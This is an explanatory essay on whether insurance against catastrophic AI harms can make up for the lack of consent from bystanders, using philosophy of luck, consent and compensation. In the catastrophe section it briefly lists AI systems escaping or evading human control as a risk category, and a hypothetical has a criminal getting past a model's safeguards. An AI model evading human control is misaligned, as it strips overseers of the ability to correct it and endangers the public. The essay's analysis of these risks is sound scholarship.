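# Insurance against catastrophic AI harms and the consent of the people exposed

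## What does insurance do, and what would it mean to consent to a risk?

Insurance against catastrophic AI harms pays for losses when an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system causes, or helps someone cause, death or damage on a very large scale. The companies that develop such systems and the businesses that use them can buy it. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe belong to neither group, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Whether a promise to pay them could partly make up, morally, for their lack of consent depends on how insurance works and what consent to a risk requires.

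In a simple hypothetical case, a company releases a model that can write and run computer code, and buys a policy under which an insurer will pay up to $500 million of any damages the company owes. A criminal gets past the model's safeguards and uses it to attack the controls of a water plant, and a woman in the town falls ill. She had never used the model, signed anything or heard of the policy, which was a contract between the company and the insurer about injuries like hers.

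The case is invented, but *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) describes a similar one, in which the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms but the pedestrian it hits does not. People hurt through someone else's use of a chatbot are starting to sue. In September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who were present at a mass shooting at a Canadian school sued OpenAI. They allege that the company could have prevented the attack by telling the police about the suspect's messages with ChatGPT (*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond, 2026).

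Developers acknowledge that the losses could be much larger. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An investor who read the warning could decline to buy the shares, but the woman in the town had no comparable decision to make.

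### How insurance works

An insurer collects a small, certain payment, called the premium, from each of many customers and promises to pay the large losses of the few who suffer them. To set the premium, the insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 households, each with a house worth $300,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it to fire in any year. The expected loss is $300 per household per year, and the insurer charges $400. Suppose also that the fires are independent, so that one house burning makes no other more likely to burn. The insurer collects $4 million a year and should expect about ten fires, costing $3 million. Some years will have more fires, but if the insurer holds another $3 million of its own capital, it can pay for 23, leaving aside its running costs. More than 23 fires would occur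 by chance only about once in 8,000 years.

Pooling makes the average loss much more predictable than any one household's loss. If each of n households has probability p of a loss of size L, the standard deviation of the average loss, a measure of its spread, is L√(p(1−p)/n). This is about $9,500 for one household and about $95 for 10,000, and it keeps shrinking as more join.

House fires are unusually well suited to insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by a large group of insurers, academics and AI company staff, lists the features that make a risk insurable. There should be many similar and independent exposures. Losses should be accidental and have a definite time, place, amount and cause. The chance of loss should be calculable, and customers should be able to afford the premium. Insurability is a matter of degree and depends partly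 on an insurer's appetite for risk.

The contract then restricts what the insurer must pay. A limit is the most the insurer will pay, commonly for all claims in a year combined. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the cover. If the townspeople in the water-plant case win $2 billion in damages, the insurer pays its $500 million and the developer owes the remaining $1.5 billion. If the developer has only $1 billion, the victims are left $500 million short. Lawyers call the company judgment-proof to that extent, meaning that it cannot pay, so the threat of having to pay does not deter it. If the policy excludes cyberattacks, the insurer pays nothing. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to other insurers.

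Insurance can also weaken the customer's incentive to take care, because the insurer now bears the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this moral hazard and expects more of it as coverage limits rise. Insurers can reduce moral hazard by leaving the customer to pay the first part of each loss (a deductible), setting the premium by the customer's own level of risk, monitoring the customer's behavior, or refusing to insure it.

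### First-party and liability insurance

First-party insurance covers the buyer's own losses. The person at risk chooses the policy and pays for it, and she or her family collects the money. Fire insurance on one's own house and life insurance both work this way.

Liability insurance covers what the buyer may come to owe other people. The party that creates the risk, here an AI developer, pays the premium and chooses the cover, including its limit and exclusions. The damages go to the injured person, who had no say in those terms. Unlike a payment under a fire policy, hers depends on the developer being legally liable, because the insurer has promised only to meet the developer's legal debts. If a court finds that the developer owes her nothing, she receives nothing, however large the policy. The insurer may still have paid for the developer's legal defense, which liability policies typically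 cover.

An AI company may well need both kinds. If its system deletes the company's own records, that is a first-party loss. If the system injures a customer or a member of the public who then sues, the loss falls under liability cover. The woman in the town could also buy first-party cover, as health or life insurance, but she would be paying for protection against a danger someone else created. Her opportunity to buy it matters to philosophers who distinguish brute luck, which affects people whatever they choose, from option luck, which results from a gamble they could have declined.

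### The conditions of consent

The kind of consent at issue here releases other people from duties they would otherwise owe (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). For example, a surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to it, but would commit assault by making the same cut without her agreement. The conditions for such consent are worked out in most detail in medical ethics. According to the standard summary, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person must have the capacity to decide and must agree voluntarily, with adequate information.

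A patient can give informed consent without knowing every fact. Views differ on whether the doctor should disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant or what this particular patient would. US courts have gradually moved away from an older rule under which doctors disclosed whatever was customary in their profession. Bioethicists also generally accept that a volunteer can give informed consent to an early trial whose side effects nobody yet knows, as long as nobody is hiding anything. This is relevant to AI, where people disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

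Disclosing a risk does not guarantee that people understand it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats understanding as a separate requirement for valid consent, so even a competent adult who agrees voluntarily must understand what she is authorizing. Volunteers in medical trials often misjudge statistical risks and overestimate what the trial will do for them. Some philosophers conclude that these volunteers' consent is invalid, while others think it is enough that the researchers gave them a fair opportunity to understand.

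Consent must also be voluntary, and coercion is the clearest way to make it involuntary. Philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she agrees. Consent is harder to judge when someone has no decent alternative. A poor man may join a risky trial because it is his only route to a drug that will save his life, and some ethicists regard his consent as involuntary. But a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with terrible side effects has no decent alternative either, and no one thinks her doctor acts wrongly in giving it to her. One reply is that the problem arises when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's does.

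Consent also requires the power to refuse, both at the start and later. Research participants can withdraw at any point, and they may not be able to sign that right away even if they want to. This condition is hard to meet when a danger spreads, because the woman in the town can refuse to use the model and still be exposed to the danger.

Consent also comes in weaker forms. A patient who silently holds out her arm for the needle gives tacit consent, because by convention the gesture means yes. When an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery, her doctors often appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what she would have said if she could have answered. This is a judgment about her, and critics object when doctors or officials present it as actual agreement.

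According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, moral requirements for consent tend to become stricter as the risk, the impact on a person's life and the degree of controversy increase. Public policy fits this pattern poorly. Hardly anyone thinks governments need each citizen's consent to change traffic rules, even though these changes greatly affect how many people die.

### Consenting to a risk and consenting to the harm

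A patient who agrees to an operation consents to the incision, which the surgeon intends and she expects. She also accepts a small chance of infection. If she gets one, it would be odd to say she consented to the infection itself, because she might well have refused the operation if she had known it would happen.

In law, consent can defeat a claim over an intentional act, such as a surgeon's incision, while the doctrine of assumption of risk can defeat a claim by someone who knowingly faced a danger and was injured by it. In *Exploring the Relationship between Consent, Assumption of Risk, and Victim Negligence*, Simons (2024) argues that the two doctrines differ in some respects but share a common core. He thinks courts are right to invoke consent more often than assumption of risk, but because of the facts of typical cases rather than any difference in principle.

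Accepting a danger is also different from giving up the right to compensation. The patient who accepts a risk of infection has not given up her right to compensation if the surgeon is careless. The woman in the town may have a legal claim that an insurer is ready to pay, without ever having accepted the danger.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals to governments, proposes that developers test their most capable models for four categories of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems escaping human control, and the automation of research and development. Anthropic chose these because the harm could be severe and difficult to reverse, and because leading AI systems could plausibly enable it in the near term. Automated research is on the list because it could speed up or magnify the other three risks.

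The framework defines catastrophic risk in terms of "significant death, injury, or damage", in line with existing state law. *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

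Insurers define a catastrophe by its financial losses and use a lower threshold. As Trout and colleagues explain, insurers use the term for an improbable event with losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They call a risk "societal-scale" when losses would exceed about $50 billion, and consider such risks almost uninsurable in private markets.

Extinction differs from all of these because, unlike a disaster that kills fifty people or even fifty million, it would leave no survivors to compensate and no economy from which to raise the money. In Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, and used a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. Trout and colleagues, who want a much larger AI insurance market,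 accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they suggest that covering risks correlated with it may help to control them.

### Many separate risks or one shared risk

A loss can be hard to insure because of its size, but also because it strikes many policyholders at once. If a single wildfire would destroy either all of the 10,000 households' homes or none, each household still faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of loss, and its expected loss is still $300. In most years the insurer pays nothing. In the year of the fire it owes $3 billion and has $7 million, enough to give each family $700 toward a $300,000 house. Saving up would not solve the problem, because collecting $3 billion at $4 million a year would take 750 years, and the fire could come in the first.

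Even a weak correlation between households' losses makes the average loss much less predictable. If ρ is the correlation between any two households' losses, which is 0 when the fires are unrelated and 1 when all the houses burn together, the standard deviation of the average loss is L√(p(1−p)(1/n + (1−1/n)ρ)). With ρ at just 0.01, the standard deviation for 10,000 households rises from about $95 to about $950, and adding more households barely lowers it.

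Insurers call it accumulation risk when policies that look separate depend on the same thing. AI is prone to it because many businesses build on a few models. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect at one of them could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

The distinction also matters for consent. Suppose a technology gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people will die each year, and the survivors can support the families of the dead. If the only danger is a single event that would kill everyone, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. A consent form that listed only the signer's own chance of dying would show the same number in both cases.

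## When does the chance to insure turn bad luck into a choice?

The best-known argument that insurance can turn a misfortune into something a person chose comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In "Equality of Resources" (1981), he considered when someone who ends up with less than her neighbors can fairly ask them to make up the difference, and argued that the answer can depend on whether she had the chance to insure. He was not discussing people who impose risks on others.

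### Dworkin's argument

Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people who land on an uninhabited island and divide its resources by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. The division is fair if nobody ends up preferring another person's bundle to her own, which Dworkin calls the envy test. The islanders then start to farm, trade and invest, and soon some have more than others. Inequality that comes from working longer hours raises no difficulty, since the others could have given up the same leisure for the same income, but inequality that comes from luck is harder to deal with.

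Dworkin defines option luck as gaining or losing by taking a particular risk that a person "should have anticipated and might have declined" (quoted in Vallentyne 2002, *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*). All other luck is brute luck. Someone who buys shares that then fall in price has bad option luck, while someone hit by a meteorite that nobody could have predicted has bad brute luck. Dworkin accepted that the difference may be a matter of degree.

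Dworkin thought the results of option luck should usually stand. If winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who enjoy a life with some risk in it, which includes the possibility of losing, could not have one. But this reasoning does not extend to an accident that blinds one of two people who live in much the same way. In a passage that Knight quotes at length in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, Dworkin points out that neither of them took a risk that the other refused, and neither needed to risk blindness to live as he wished. So the blind man has a claim to some of what the sighted man has.

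Suppose that two men face the same chance of going blind, both know the odds, and an insurer offers both the same policy. One buys it and the other does not. If an accident then blinds them both, both have had bad brute luck, but only one collects a payment. That difference comes from their decisions about the policy, and each decision was a gamble. If neither goes blind, the man who insured has spent his premium for nothing, and he cannot ask the other to refund half of it. Dworkin argues that the case in which only the uninsured man goes blind cannot be treated differently, because the gap between the two men still results from a gamble that both could take or refuse on equal terms.

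The man who declined cover therefore has no claim, on grounds of equality, to a share of the other man's resources. In Dworkin's account, the accident is still bad brute luck, because the man never gambled with his eyes. But the difference between his position and that of others who had the same risk and the same offer has become option luck. It does not follow that he agreed to go blind, or to let anyone expose him to the danger.

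### Insurance that nobody bought

Many people never get the chance to insure. Some have a disability from birth, and others develop one "before they have either sufficient knowledge or funds to insure", as Dworkin wrote in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *dworkin and free market*. He proposed a hypothetical insurance market for them. A government would estimate how much cover the average person would have bought if everyone had equal wealth and an equal chance of the disability. It would then collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits to people with the disability.

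The estimate depends on what the imaginary buyers know. Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004) lists the conditions Dworkin set when he applied the idea to medicine. The buyers start with fair shares of wealth and know as much about risks, costs and procedures as a very good doctor, but they do not know any particular person's odds. They might know how common sickle-cell disease is in the whole population, but not that Black people are more likely to have it. Dworkin thought that people in this position would leave some misfortunes uncovered because they would rather spend the money while they were young and healthy. His theory therefore limits what a society must spend on its unluckiest members, and such a limit is hard to derive from many theories of equality.

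Hypothetical insurance involves no actual choice. Someone who turns down a real policy keeps the premium, knows what he is giving up, and cannot complain later because he made the decision, whereas a woman who has been blind from birth had no such decision to make. Pomona College's course notes for *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being Fall 2017* (2017) say that hypothetical insurance does not convert brute luck into option luck as real insurance does, although Dworkin believed it was as close as anyone could get. The average policy may also suit her badly. She might have bought twice as much cover, or the average benefit might not pay for adequate food and housing, a worry raised in the notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being Fall 2023* (2023).

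Hypothetical insurance has the same standing as the hypothetical consent of an unconscious patient. A government can use it to decide how much to pay a person, but not to claim that she took a gamble and lost.

### What the cover must achieve

Dworkin's two men could both buy a policy, but Dworkin did not require that the policy make up for blindness. Otsuka objected to this in *Luck, insurance, and equality* (2002). Williams and Otsuka debated the objection two years later in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, where Williams, who defends Dworkin, sets it out in detail.

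Otsuka grants that a person who turns down insurance has no complaint of inequality if she is then unlucky, provided that the insurance was reasonably priced and would have compensated her fully. A payment fully compensates her for blindness, for example, if she would be indifferent between being blind with the payment and being sighted without it. For some people and some losses, no payment is large enough.

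Otsuka holds that the inequality between the blind and the sighted remains unjust if no such policy is on sale at a reasonable price. This is so whether the blind person declined a partial policy, bought one, or paid an unreasonable price for a full one. None of her options was good enough for others to tell her that the result was her own doing. If she bought partial cover, she still envies people who can see, so the distribution fails the envy test.

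If money cannot make up for a severe disability, the only way to remove the envy is to make everyone else worse off, so Otsuka concludes that equality of resources would require "mutually shared misery". He can accept that conclusion because he thinks other values may outweigh equality. Dworkin regarded equality as the sovereign political virtue, so he could not give that answer. He replied that people should be "equally situated with respect to risk", but that equality does not require them to end up in equal positions once the risk has resolved.

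Otsuka had anticipated the reply and answered it with an example. Everyone in a society reaches adulthood with the same resources and the same chance of developing a horrible mental illness, which at first nobody can treat or insure against. Those who fall ill will have far less than the others through no choice of their own. Then people become able to buy very expensive insurance for a treatment that hardly works. Finally, researchers discover a miracle cure, and cheap insurance will pay for it. Otsuka thinks the discovery obviously brings society closer to equality. But if equality required only an equal chance to insure, the society would have been equal before the cure.

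Dworkin denied that the cure improves equality. He thought it only raised the new question of whether everyone has an equal chance to provide for it. Williams makes this easier to accept by separating justice as a guide to decisions from justice as a property of the world. When nobody can do anything about an illness, no decision about it is unjust, but a person can still regret that the world contains it. Williams also argues that imposing full protection on everyone is unfair to people who would prefer less cover and more money. It is like selling land only in stadium-sized plots when some buyers want a tennis court. Otsuka (2004) replied that a distribution can be just because everyone had the same chance to insure, and still not be fair.

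The two sides are fairly close by this point, and their remaining disagreement matters less for consent than the example does. Before anyone can treat the illness or insure against it, everyone has the same odds, so Dworkin's equality of risk holds completely even though nobody has chosen anything. Equal exposure may be enough for equality, but it does not show that people accepted it.

### When every option carries some risk

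An offer can also fail to give someone a choice because all of her options are dangerous. Vallentyne describes two travelers in a storm who know they face the same chance of a lightning strike whether they stop or go on. Both stop, and lightning hits one of them. Their decision was fully informed but could not affect their risk, so Vallentyne treats the outcome as brute luck, just as if they had made no decision. He suggests that an outcome is brute luck when a person could not reasonably have avoided the possibility of it. The word "reasonably" is needed because a traveler could escape most lightning by lying on the ground all the time.

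Vallentyne then shows that avoidance is too simple a test. A person choosing between a 99 percent and a 1 percent chance of winning a prize cannot rule out losing, but she has a lot of influence over whether she does. If the choice were between 50 percent and 50.00001 percent, she would have almost none, and it would be strange for such a tiny difference to turn the whole outcome into option luck. It seems better to count an outcome as option luck to the extent that she could influence it, though Vallentyne doubts there is a plausible way to work out how much of an outcome that is.

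Martin Sandbu, a philosopher and economist whose proposal Vallentyne summarizes, handles cases with no risk-free option by defining brute luck as the luck present in the least risky reasonable option. Suppose a merchant must send her goods either by road, where bandits take one load in a hundred, or by sea, where freight is cheaper but storms sink three loads in a hundred. If she uses the road and bandits rob her, she has had bad brute luck. If she uses the sea, she has chosen to add two chances in a hundred of losing her goods, and only that added risk is a matter of option luck.

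Buying insurance can be treated as one more of the merchant's options. If she can insure the full value of the load, her safest option is to accept the small, certain cost of the premium, and by declining the policy she takes on the entire risk of loss. If the policy would cover only half the load, the other half is at risk whatever she does, so losing that half remains brute luck. This seems a sensible position between Dworkin and Otsuka, because it holds people responsible for refusing insurance only to the extent that it would have covered their loss. A drawback of Sandbu's definition is that someone must first decide which options are reasonable, and the ideal of equality does not settle that.

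### Responsibility for a choice and for its outcome

The argument so far has assumed that a person who takes a genuine gamble is responsible for losing it. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, rejects this. He imagines a motorcyclist who briefly rides without a helmet to feel the wind in his hair, crashes while it is off, and falls into a coma. The motorcyclist needs a very costly operation that a helmet would have made unnecessary. Although he chose to ride without the helmet, he did not choose the head injury, and with even a little luck nothing would have happened.

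Fleurbaey argues that the conclusion follows from both main accounts of responsibility. If people are responsible only for what they control, a gambler is responsible for placing the bet but not for losing it. If people are responsible for their goals and preferences, as Dworkin thought, a gambler may be responsible for liking risk, but hardly any gambler wants to lose. To measure luck, Fleurbaey would group people who were identical before the risk resolved and rank them by how well they fared afterwards. Someone at the tenth percentile has had worse luck than someone at the fifteenth, and neither wanted to rank so low.

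One policy that follows, which Fleurbaey attributes to Le Grand, is that each smoker should bear the average cost of smoking. Smokers who stay healthy would pay taxes to help those who become ill. By the same reasoning, a person who declines insurance priced at exactly the expected loss should bear the average cost of declining, which equals the premium she saved. She would owe the premium after all and receive the cover, so insurance would in effect be compulsory.

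Dworkin objected that full sharing would abolish gambling and the way of life of people who enjoy it. Fleurbaey answers by counting the enjoyment or dread of risk as part of how well a life goes, and he accepts that governments may have to permit some risky activities. In arguing for judging by results, he also assumes that observers know how many people will lose, but not which ones. That assumption fits 10,000 unrelated house fires better than a single wildfire that burns every house or none, although Fleurbaey thinks most of the argument would hold without it.

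Knight reaches a similar view by considering gambles that no sensible person would refuse. Lucky and Unlucky can each choose between a guaranteed 100 units of benefit and a gamble with a 95 percent chance of 200 and a 5 percent chance of 100. The gamble cannot leave them worse off, so both take it. Lucky gets 200 and Unlucky gets 100. By Dworkin's definition this is option luck, since Unlucky could have declined, but that seems a hollow thing to tell her when accepting was the only reasonable choice. Knight proposes that people should receive the expected results of their choices, which would be 195 each in a large group of such gamblers.

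Philosophers who keep the idea of option luck disagree about what makes a person responsible for an outcome. Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, distinguish readings based on choice from readings based on control. In their example, Bert rides his motorcycle recklessly and has an accident that would have happened even if he had ridden carefully. He must bear his injuries on the choice-based reading, because he chose to be reckless, but not on the control-based reading, because he had no control over whether the accident occurred.

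Insurance can produce the same split. Suppose a woman turns down flood cover, and the flood that ruins her house also bankrupts the insurer. She chose to gamble, but the policy would have paid nothing. The control-based reading gives the more plausible answer, since the insurer's promise was not a real chance to escape the loss. A defender of the choice-based reading could reply that she did not know the policy would pay nothing when she decided to keep her money.

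Critics object that both readings are too harsh. In Elizabeth Anderson's example, which Brouwer and Kloeg quote, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. When the rescuers learn that he has no insurance, they leave him to die at the roadside. Some philosophers accept that this would not be unfair to him. Others add a principle that limits which consequences a person must bear, so that he might owe money for the damage without forfeiting his life. Still others argue that equality itself requires public insurance. The last two replies are more attractive, and both imply that a person who declines insurance need not bear all the consequences alone.

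### Losing a house, sight or life

Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of suffering each of three losses, and that insurers price cover at the expected loss, adding nothing for costs or profit. Each $1,000 of cover then costs $1 a year.

A house worth $300,000 costs $300 a year to insure. An owner who buys the policy is $300 poorer whether or not the house burns down. If it does, the policy fully compensates her, except for photographs and other things with no market price. Her neighbor knew the odds and could easily have spared $300, but chose not to insure. If his house burns down, Dworkin, Otsuka and Sandbu would all classify the loss as option luck, but Fleurbaey would charge him the $300 and pay for the house.

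Sight has no market price, so how much cover is enough depends on the person. One person might judge that $2 million would leave her as well off blind as sighted, and she could buy that much cover for $2,000 a year. Whether that premium is reasonable depends on her income. For a painter who lives for her work, perhaps no sum would be enough. Dworkin would let the results stand in both cases if the two people had equal wealth, faced the same odds and were offered the same insurance. Otsuka would let them stand only in the first case, and only if the premium was reasonable. If the painter turned down a $300,000 policy and then went blind, Sandbu's approach would hold her responsible for forgoing the $300,000 and treat the rest of her loss as brute luck.

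A $1 million life policy costs $1,000 a year and pays the family of the person who dies. It may replace all the income they would lose, so if a couple considered the policy and refused it, the family's loss of that income can be option luck. But the person who dies does not receive the payment, and no amount of money makes u(dead, w + c) equal to u(alive, w) unless she cared only about what she left to others. By Otsuka's test, her death remains brute luck however fair or affordable the premium is. Dworkin's equality of risk may still hold, but it determines what survivors owe one another and does not compensate her.

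### The conditions for the conversion

For the chance to insure to turn a person's bad luck into option luck, four conditions must hold.

1. She knows, or could reasonably find out, roughly what the odds are when she decides.
2. She can afford the premium without giving up something she needs.
3. The cover is sufficient to make her whole, and the insurer will be able to pay.
4. If the cover is not sufficient, she has some reasonable way to avoid the risk itself.

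Odds that people once knew can change. Someone who buys a cheap house in a well-documented disaster area is making a calculated gamble, according to the Prindle Institute (2022), but wildfire and flood seasons have grown longer and worse. A family that built in a safe place several decades ago may now live in the path of disaster without having taken that gamble. People also run some risks that are entirely unknown at the time. Vallentyne's example is a man in the late 1970s who could have lowered his chance of catching AIDS by abstaining from unprotected sex, but who could not have foreseen the disease.

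The price condition rules out offers of insurance that people cannot afford. Dworkin's argument assumes that people start with equal wealth. A poor family that declines a $2,000 policy because it needs the money for rent has not shown that it is willing to bear the risk.

Being able to insure against a risk and being able to avoid it can partly substitute for each other. A fully insured owner avoids the financial loss from a fire she cannot prevent. When no policy can fully compensate a person, the risk counts as her choice only if she could have avoided it. A mountaineer who could have stayed at home, for example, can suffer bad option luck even without insurance.

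Williams gives two reasons for doubting that being able to avoid a risk matters so much. First, someone who refuses to gamble still ends up worse off than those who gamble and win, so nobody can avoid every risk of being worse off than others. Second, Williams imagines a patient who will almost certainly die soon and painlessly unless she takes a drug that may cure her or may kill her slowly. She has no reasonable alternative to the drug, yet the decision is hers, and others can hold her responsible for the result. This example shows that people can have authority over a choice between bad options. But the patient chose only which danger to face, not whether to be in danger.

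### When someone else buys the insurance

All of these arguments concern insurance that the exposed person could have bought for herself. Her refusal counts against her because she was offered the insurance. When an AI developer buys liability insurance, the offer goes to the developer, and the woman who fell ill after the attack on her town's water plant had nothing to accept or refuse. The policy may make her more likely to receive her damages, which is a real benefit, but it meets none of the four conditions, because they all depend on a decision that she could make. Her illness remains brute luck because the gamble of releasing the model was the developer's.

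Even if she could have bought health or life insurance at a fair price, Dworkin's argument would apply only to what she could ask of neighbors who faced the same danger and had the same offer. It would not release the developer from responsibility. Williams defends the insurance approach but allows that injustice persists when thieves take people's property and redistribute it at random, even if everyone could have bought theft insurance. Unlike a thief, an AI developer may have a good justification for the risks it creates, but her failure to insure is not one.

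## What can money restore when the loss is a life?

Life insurance fails Otsuka's test of full compensation because the person who dies does not receive the payment. Insurers could offer much larger sums, but *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) shows that a sensible person would usually decline to buy full compensation for an irreplaceable loss, even at a fair price and even if she could collect the money herself.

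### Fair insurance for an irreplaceable loss

Cook and Graham call a thing irreplaceable if, roughly, its owner cannot buy anything she regards as equivalent. Their examples include family snapshots, a pet, good health and the life of a spouse or child. The owner can still value such a thing, but that value may change with her wealth because no market price fixes it.

Fair insurance lets a person move money from the future in which she keeps something to the future in which she loses it, at a rate that matches the odds. She gains by moving more money until an extra dollar would be equally useful in both futures. With a house, she reaches that point when the payout covers the price of a new one, and she is then equally well off whether or not the old one burns. With something irreplaceable, she can reach that point and still be much worse off in the future in which she loses it.

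Suppose a woman has wealth of 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing something irreplaceable. Let her utility, a numerical measure of how well off she is, be 2√w if she keeps it and √w if she loses it, where w is her wealth. Without a contract, her expected utility is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10, or 19.

A fair contract leaves her average wealth at 100. If she has x when she keeps the thing and y when she loses it, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 100. An extra unit of wealth adds 1/√x to her utility in the first case and 1/(2√y) in the second. The best fair contract makes these equal, so x = 4y, and she has about 108 if she keeps the thing and about 27 if she loses it. Full compensation would make her equally well off in both cases, which requires √y = 2√x, or four times as much wealth after the loss as without it.

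| Contract | Wealth if kept | Wealth if lost | Utility if kept | Utility if lost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 19 |
| Best fair contract | 108 | 27 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 19.2 |
| Full compensation | 77 | 308 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The best contract is the reverse of insurance. She receives about 8 if she keeps the thing and pays about 73 if she loses it, because money benefits her more while she still has the thing. Full compensation removes all her risk, but it costs her 23 in the nine cases out of ten in which she keeps the thing and would benefit most from the money.

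She would pay up to 9.75, almost a tenth of her wealth, to remove the danger altogether, because 2√90.25 is also 19. The same preferences lead her to spend nothing on insurance. Her refusal to insure is therefore rational and does not mean that she accepts the loss.

The reverse bet depends on assuming that the loss halves the usefulness of an extra unit of money. But someone who becomes disabled may need money more than before. Cook and Graham treat lost earnings and similar costs as a separate financial loss, which a person would insure in full before deciding about the rest. In some of their other examples she then buys extra cover, and in others none. Their more modest general result is that a person who would pay more to keep something irreplaceable as she grows richer will buy less than full compensation at a fair price. They think this is true of most irreplaceable things for most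 owners, and could not think of a clear exception.

One example is a household that insures each member for what that person contributes to its finances, plus the cost of a funeral. Its demand for insurance on a dependent child would be negative. Nobody would infer from the lack of a policy that the parents accept the child's death.

Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market sets benefits by what the average person would have bought. If the average person had the preferences in the worked example, the scheme would have the awkward result of taxing the people who had suffered the loss and paying the people who had not.

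Cook and Graham conclude that full compensation for injury and death is inefficient because the awards exceed what people would choose to insure for. That reasoning fits insurance that people buy for themselves. But the woman who fell ill after the attack on her town's water plant pays no premium for the developer's liability policy, so she has no reason to prefer a smaller award. Cook and Graham also argue that full awards would push companies to spend more on safety than is efficient, and this argument does not depend on who pays the premium.

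### Replacing means and substituting ends

Even a payment that leaves someone as well off as before may not give back what she lost. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, distinguishes two kinds of compensation. One kind replaces a person's means, so she can pursue the same ends. An artificial leg helps someone who has lost a leg to keep walking, and a sighted assistant helps a blind person to keep reading. The other kind substitutes different ends. A bereaved man who is given a Mediterranean cruise may, in principle, end up as satisfied with his life as he was before, but by different things.

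Economists usually ignore the difference, because someone who is indifferent between two bundles of goods has no complaint about receiving one rather than the other. Goodin replies that people build their lives around particular goals and that nobody else may swap those goals for others without asking them. If someone sells your house without your permission, he cannot justify the sale by saying that he got an exceptionally good price, or that you would have agreed if he had been able to reach you.

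One objection is that people often sell irreplaceable things. A painter can sell a canvas that nobody could reproduce and have no grievance afterwards. Goodin accepts this but points out that the painter chose to sell. If he is right, compensation that substitutes other ends for the ones a person has lost is acceptable when that person has agreed to the exchange, so it depends on consent and cannot replace it.

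Goodin thinks a policy can be right even if it causes losses that nobody can replace. When a British commission was choosing the site of a third London airport, it asked residents what price would compensate them for leaving their homes, and 8 percent said they would not move at any price. Goodin thinks the government might still have been right to build the airport, but that it could not have told those residents that the payment left them no grounds for complaint.

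Existing compensation schemes mostly replace the means people have lost. Goodin cites a survey of eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain, of which only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost faculties, and the sums were usually small. In another essay, in Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), he argues that the purpose of compensation is to let people carry on with plans they had reasonably made, so it must be prompt, certain and complete. If the woman in the town recovered, damages could do this by replacing her wages and paying her doctors. If she were left in permanent pain, part of her award could only offer her other satisfactions. If she died, she could neither resume her plans nor enjoy new satisfactions.

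Money may also fail to address the conduct that caused the loss. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, as Chapman summarizes him, separates the harm a person suffers from the disrespect shown in wronging her, and thinks that money can repair only the harm. Hayenhjelm writes in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos* that, on the dominant view, compensation cannot fully repair a moral injury without punishment or an apology. An insurer's payment under a contract is not an apology from the developer.

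### Pricing the risk of death

Governments approve roads, dams and power plants knowing that some people will die as a result. One traditional way to judge such projects is to ask whether those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, observes that this test breaks down if a project kills someone immediately and he cannot leave money to anyone, because no finite sum would compensate him. Many economists, following Ezra Mishan, avoided the problem by instead pricing the risk of death before anyone knew who would die.

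Suppose a project will kill one of 1,000 people, each of whom has $1 million and cares only about money she will live to spend. To accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, each needs about $1,001, because 0.999 × $1,001,001 is $1 million. The payments add up to about $1 million, and the project goes ahead if other people gain more than that. Now suppose, as in one of Broome's cases, that a computer has already put the victim's name in a sealed box. If someone opens it, the other 999 people no longer need any payment, but no sum will satisfy the victim, so the compensation required for the same death rises from about $1 million to an infinite amount.

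Broome thinks a government that relies on the first figure exploits people's ignorance. The unfairness is clearest when officials know who will die and have not told them, but he argues that relying on the figure is just as unfair when nobody could find out. The method can also favor a project that kills a thousand unidentified people over one that kills a single known person.

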